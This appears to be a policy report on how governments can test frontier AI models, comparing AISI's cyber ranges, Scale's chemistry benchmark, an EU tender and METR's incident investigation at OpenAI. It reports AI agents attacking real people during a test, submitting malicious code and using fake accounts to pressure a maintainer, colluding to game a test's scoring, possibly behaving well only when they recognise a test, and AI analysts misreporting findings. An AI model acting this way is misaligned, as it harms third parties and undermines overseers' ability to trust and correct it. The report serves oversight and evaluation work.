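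The test very quickly stopped being a challenge. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reports that no model had completed even its small, weakly defended range before April. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The Institute for Progress assumed in its costing that tests would last for years.

Building the test cost more than running it. At the median costs, the 23 successful runs together used less than $7,000 of computing. If six people spent five months building it at £105,000 a year each, the middle of AISI's advertised salary range, their pay alone came to about £260,000.

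Zero Energy is still useful because AISI plans to try it on models from other developers. It could also show when open-weight models, which anyone can download, reach the same level. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027, and users could remove its safeguards. AISI can give ministers that forecast because it ran the same kinds of test on open-weight and closed models.

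Before developers release a model, the institute also tells them about weaknesses it finds. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the total at "dozens of vulnerabilities", citing the annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department has an interest in reporting a large number, and the count doesn't show how serious the weaknesses were or how many the developers fixed.

### Two testers, one model, different answers

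Irregular, a private company that evaluates models' cyber abilities, also tested GPT-6 Astra and concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In AISI's later tests, the same model broke into a hardened network in every completed run.

Both findings may be right, because Irregular and AISI built different targets and "hardened" has no agreed definition. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also gives the model only 52 per cent for evasion, which presumably means avoiding detection. Nobody was watching AISI's network, so poor evasion would not have affected the model's results there. GPT-6 Astra might have failed much more often against alert defenders.

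Strong models also got similar scores on Irregular's shorter challenges. In simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 94 per cent, so an official who saw only those scores might have thought the older model nearly as dangerous. On Zero Energy, Astra succeeded on every attempt and Sol on none. A long test in which the model has to plan every step can show differences that don't appear in short exercises.

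OpenAI had been more cautious than Irregular. In August, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. This is a point in favour of developers' own testing, since OpenAI reached the more alarming conclusion almost four months before AISI published. It also had the deepest access and needed nobody's permission.

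OpenAI's safeguard figures are harder to use. It reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement if both models faced equally hard attempts. But OpenAI chose the attempts, and an outsider who hasn't seen them can't tell whether a determined attacker would succeed more often.

An official who received all three assessments of GPT-6 Astra would have had to ask each tester what it meant by a hardened target, how long the model had to attack it and whether anyone was defending it. Asking those questions requires expertise but not a laboratory, which is a stronger argument for a small team of experienced checkers than for a government that runs every test itself.

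### The incident during AISI's own testing

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a cyber test. Some of the agents being tested had gone beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and disclosed it a week later.

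AISI had run the exercise 122 times with several models, and agents misbehaved in ten of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to its model Mythos 5, which misbehaved in about 21 per cent of its 43 runs, compared with roughly 1 per cent for the other models. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI found no evidence of harm.

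The conditions that made the test informative also made it dangerous. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, and Mythos 5 was running without its cyber safeguards. A government that wants to know the worst a model can do has to test it under these conditions, and is then responsible for containing it.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of the work around 1 October. By then, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had restricted internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran, and reviewed how it designs them. The incident interrupted the institute's most sensitive cyber testing for about two months and took staff time from several teams. It does not seem to have damaged developers' trust in AISI, since OpenAI gave it GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards six weeks later.

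Hiring contractors would not remove this risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during cyber tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Anthropic did not find one of the cases, from January, until August. AISI noticed its own incident while the test was still under way, so on this evidence the government's tester was the more alert of the two.

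AISI and Anthropic both investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did and published their analyses on the same day in October. Both found it to be the most aggressive of the models they tried. When AISI (2026) replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they thought they were being tested.

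The two organisations disagreed about what that improvement means, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training may have made the newer models safer, or the models may recognise tests and behave well in them. Officials need to know which, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass every government evaluation and still be dangerous. Anthropic can look for an answer in its models' training and inner workings, but AISI, without the weights or training records, can only vary the scenario and watch what the model does.

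### Scale's chemistry benchmark

Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI companies and governments, published a benchmark called DualChem in October 2026. It is the first product of a research agreement Scale signed with the US testing centre in February 2025. Under this kind of agreement, the government can contribute staff and facilities but cannot pay its partner, so the centre spent little on the benchmark beyond its employees' time.

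DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry that someone could use for good or harm, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the roughly 30 models tested typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly.

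The models were worse at handling risky questions than at chemistry. Their assessments of a question's risk often differed from those of experts, and they answered most of the questions they had identified as possibly dangerous. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. This is useful to a government because it points to a specific flaw in developers' safeguards.

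DualChem scores are weak evidence of how much a model helps a beginner, although Scale also says the test can indicate this. A correct answer helps only if a beginner can understand it and act on it, and testing this requires a trial that compares people who have the model's help with people who do not.

The government chose chemistry as the subject, a sensible division of labour because Scale knows how to build benchmarks and officials know which threats worry them. The first benchmark took 20 months to appear, four times as long as Zero Energy. The delay may not be Scale's fault, since the centre changed its name twice and lost several leaders in that time.

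The weak point of Scale's tests is their independence. Meta, whose models CAISSI may need to test, bought about 49 per cent of Scale in 2025 and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Scale keeps its questions private so that models can't learn the answers in training. This is good practice, but the government has to trust a company that Meta nearly half owns to protect the questions. CAISSI could reduce this risk by writing a second set of questions that Scale never sees and checking whether Meta's models do suspiciously better on Scale's.

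### The European Commission's tender

The European Commission pays its contractors directly. In 2025 it invited bids for technical help with AI safety worth €9.08 million, divided into six lots. Five of them cover types of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation
- broader risks to society

The sixth lot is for software to run tests on agents. The contractors' tasks include working out how each kind of harm could happen and building tests for it.

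This arrangement is more independent than Scale's, provided the Commission excludes bidders that depend on developers for their income. It also gives the AI Office tests in fields where it may have only one or two specialists. But the funding averages only about €1.5 million per lot, enough to employ perhaps four or five people for three years at €100,000 a year each. One METR investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days, so the funding for one lot would cover the computing for about four such investigations, with nothing left for salaries.

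The Commission will learn the most if its contracts require contractors to hand over the tests, code and raw results and train its staff to use them. If contractors deliver only reports, the AI Office will have to hire them again for the next model. The Office should also have at least one employee in each of the six fields who can rerun part of a contractor's work.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

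METR's work on the Hugging Face attack shows that an independent group can find out a lot when a developer opens its records. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying more to learn how the test would score them than to steal the answers.

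The investigators read the agents' reasoning, interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and traced messages back to the agents that sent them. A test through a public interface could not have produced their findings, which they published on 26 August, six weeks after the attack.

OpenAI set important limits, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes candidly:

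- OpenAI chose the period under investigation, which left out the agents' later break-in to its own systems.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions. These did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the company's remedies would prevent a repeat.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says it removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions.
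- The investigators could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had locked it away.

METR accepted no payment apart from the computing credits, but it still had reason to be gentle because it needs good relations with developers and did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. It says these concerns influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. A government investigator with a legal right to the records would have had less reason to worry about future invitations.

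The investigation also improved after METR asked for more transcripts. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 that it selected itself. When METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided a much larger set, which led to substantial changes in the report. OpenAI deserves credit for agreeing to a request it could have refused.

METR had earlier set out what a full inquiry would need, including a search of the model's training for the cause. The Decoder reports that METR thought this could take weeks or months. The six days at OpenAI covered most of the questions about what happened but none about the cause. Officials need to know the cause to prevent a repeat, but no law in the UK or the US currently gives a testing body the right to look for it.

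METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to 30. Unless OpenAI showed officials the private report, governments saw only the published version.

### How the arrangements compare

| | AISI's own tests | Scale with CAISSI | Contractors paid by the EU | METR at OpenAI | Developers' own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
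| Independence | High, but needs developers' goodwill | Weak, given Meta's stake | High if bidders have no ties to developers | Fair: unpaid, but OpenAI set limits | None |
| Depth | High on what models can do, lower on why | Narrow | Depends on the AI Office's access | Very high on one incident | Potentially the highest |
| Speed | Days, once a test exists | 20 months to the first benchmark | Slow to start | Six weeks after the attack | Fastest |
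| Main cost to government | Staff | Staff time | €9.08 million for six lots | None | None |
| Secrecy | Publishes much of its work | Results public, questions private | For the Commission to decide | Public, after OpenAI's redactions | The developer decides |
| What government keeps | Tests, code and experienced staff | A benchmark that a company controls | Whatever the contract requires | A public report | Whatever the developer discloses |

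Of the five arrangements, AISI's is the best for repeatedly testing what models can do. The people who build one range learn how to build the next, and they can compare models from different companies. Several other national institutes also use AISI's testing software, Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

METR's arrangement is better for investigating incidents, though a government could improve on it by setting the scope itself and keeping the right to publish. It could still hire METR to do the work. Benchmarks in a narrow subject are the easiest work to contract out, because officials can inspect the questions and rerun the whole test cheaply.

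Secrecy is a drawback for all three kinds of test. The US centre has published no evaluations of American models since the halt in June, so outsiders can't compare its work with AISI's. If it tested GPT-6 Astra, publishing the result could help explain why Irregular's and AISI's results differed.

### Whether AI tools can replace testers

AI systems already do some of the testers' work and could reduce the number of staff a government needs. The evidence suggests they are much better at running experiments and searching records than at judging what the results mean.

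AI models are strongest at research that a computer can score. In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model and the experts each chose experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each task. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

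Much of a testing body's work resembles those tasks. Staff try different setups to find out what a model can do, and use a score to judge whether each change helped. A system that chooses experiments well could do much of this work with little supervision.

Judging proposals is a different skill, and in August 2026 *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested whether models could pick the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4 per cent of the time, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

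The same model had just broken into AISI's hardest network in every run. Its failure on *TASTE* suggests that skill at hacking is a poor guide to skill at judging research. A break-in either succeeds or fails, so a model can learn from its mistakes as it goes. It gets no such feedback when judging which research proposal is wiser, or whether a developer's argument that a model is safe holds up. *TASTE* did not directly test whether models can judge safety arguments, but that is probably at least as hard as judging proposals, since developers write their arguments to persuade.

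METR's investigation shows both the benefits and the problems. Three people had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR says the inquiry would have been "completely infeasible" in that time without the agents.

The AI analysts also made mistakes that METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would mostly have avoided. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and one described plainly deceptive behaviour as harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5 per cent of the agents.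 METR found no sign that its analysts had lied to protect the other agents, but it could not rule that out.

Anthropic had a similar experience. Its first search for incidents used AI agents to look through about 141,000 transcripts but missed a whole set of tests with internet access. Staff found those tests while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found no further incident as serious as the four Anthropic already knew about. No government could hire enough people to read 9.2 million transcripts, but the prospect of an outside investigation led Anthropic to the incident its agents had missed.

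AI analysis is also expensive. METR's credits came to about $22,000 per investigator per day, around 16 times the Institute for Progress's estimate of a technical employee's daily cost. The tools saved time but not money. The $5.7 million that the institute budgets for the centre's computing would cover about 14 investigations of this size if the centre spent it on nothing else.

Larger savings are possible in routine work. The institute's plan for a fully equipped US centre includes about 109 people to build and run tests. If half as many could do the same work with AI tools, the centre would need about 54 fewer staff and save roughly $19 million a year. But models are improving so quickly that the centre would probably have to spend most of the savings on new tests. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the first models to beat it did so on their first attempt.

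AI tools are least able to replace senior staff, who decide what to test, notice when an analysis looks wrong and tell a minister how much confidence to place in it. Developers also pay these people the most. A testing body that relied heavily on AI could therefore be smaller, but it would have to pay a higher average salary, and each departure would do more damage.

A testing body that used AI analysts would also depend on developers in a new way, because the best tools come from the companies it oversees. It could avoid the worst conflict of interest by never using a company's model to investigate that company. It could also hide some known incidents among the records it gives the AI analysts and count how many they find. If they found only seven out of ten, staff could expect that the analysts had also missed real incidents.
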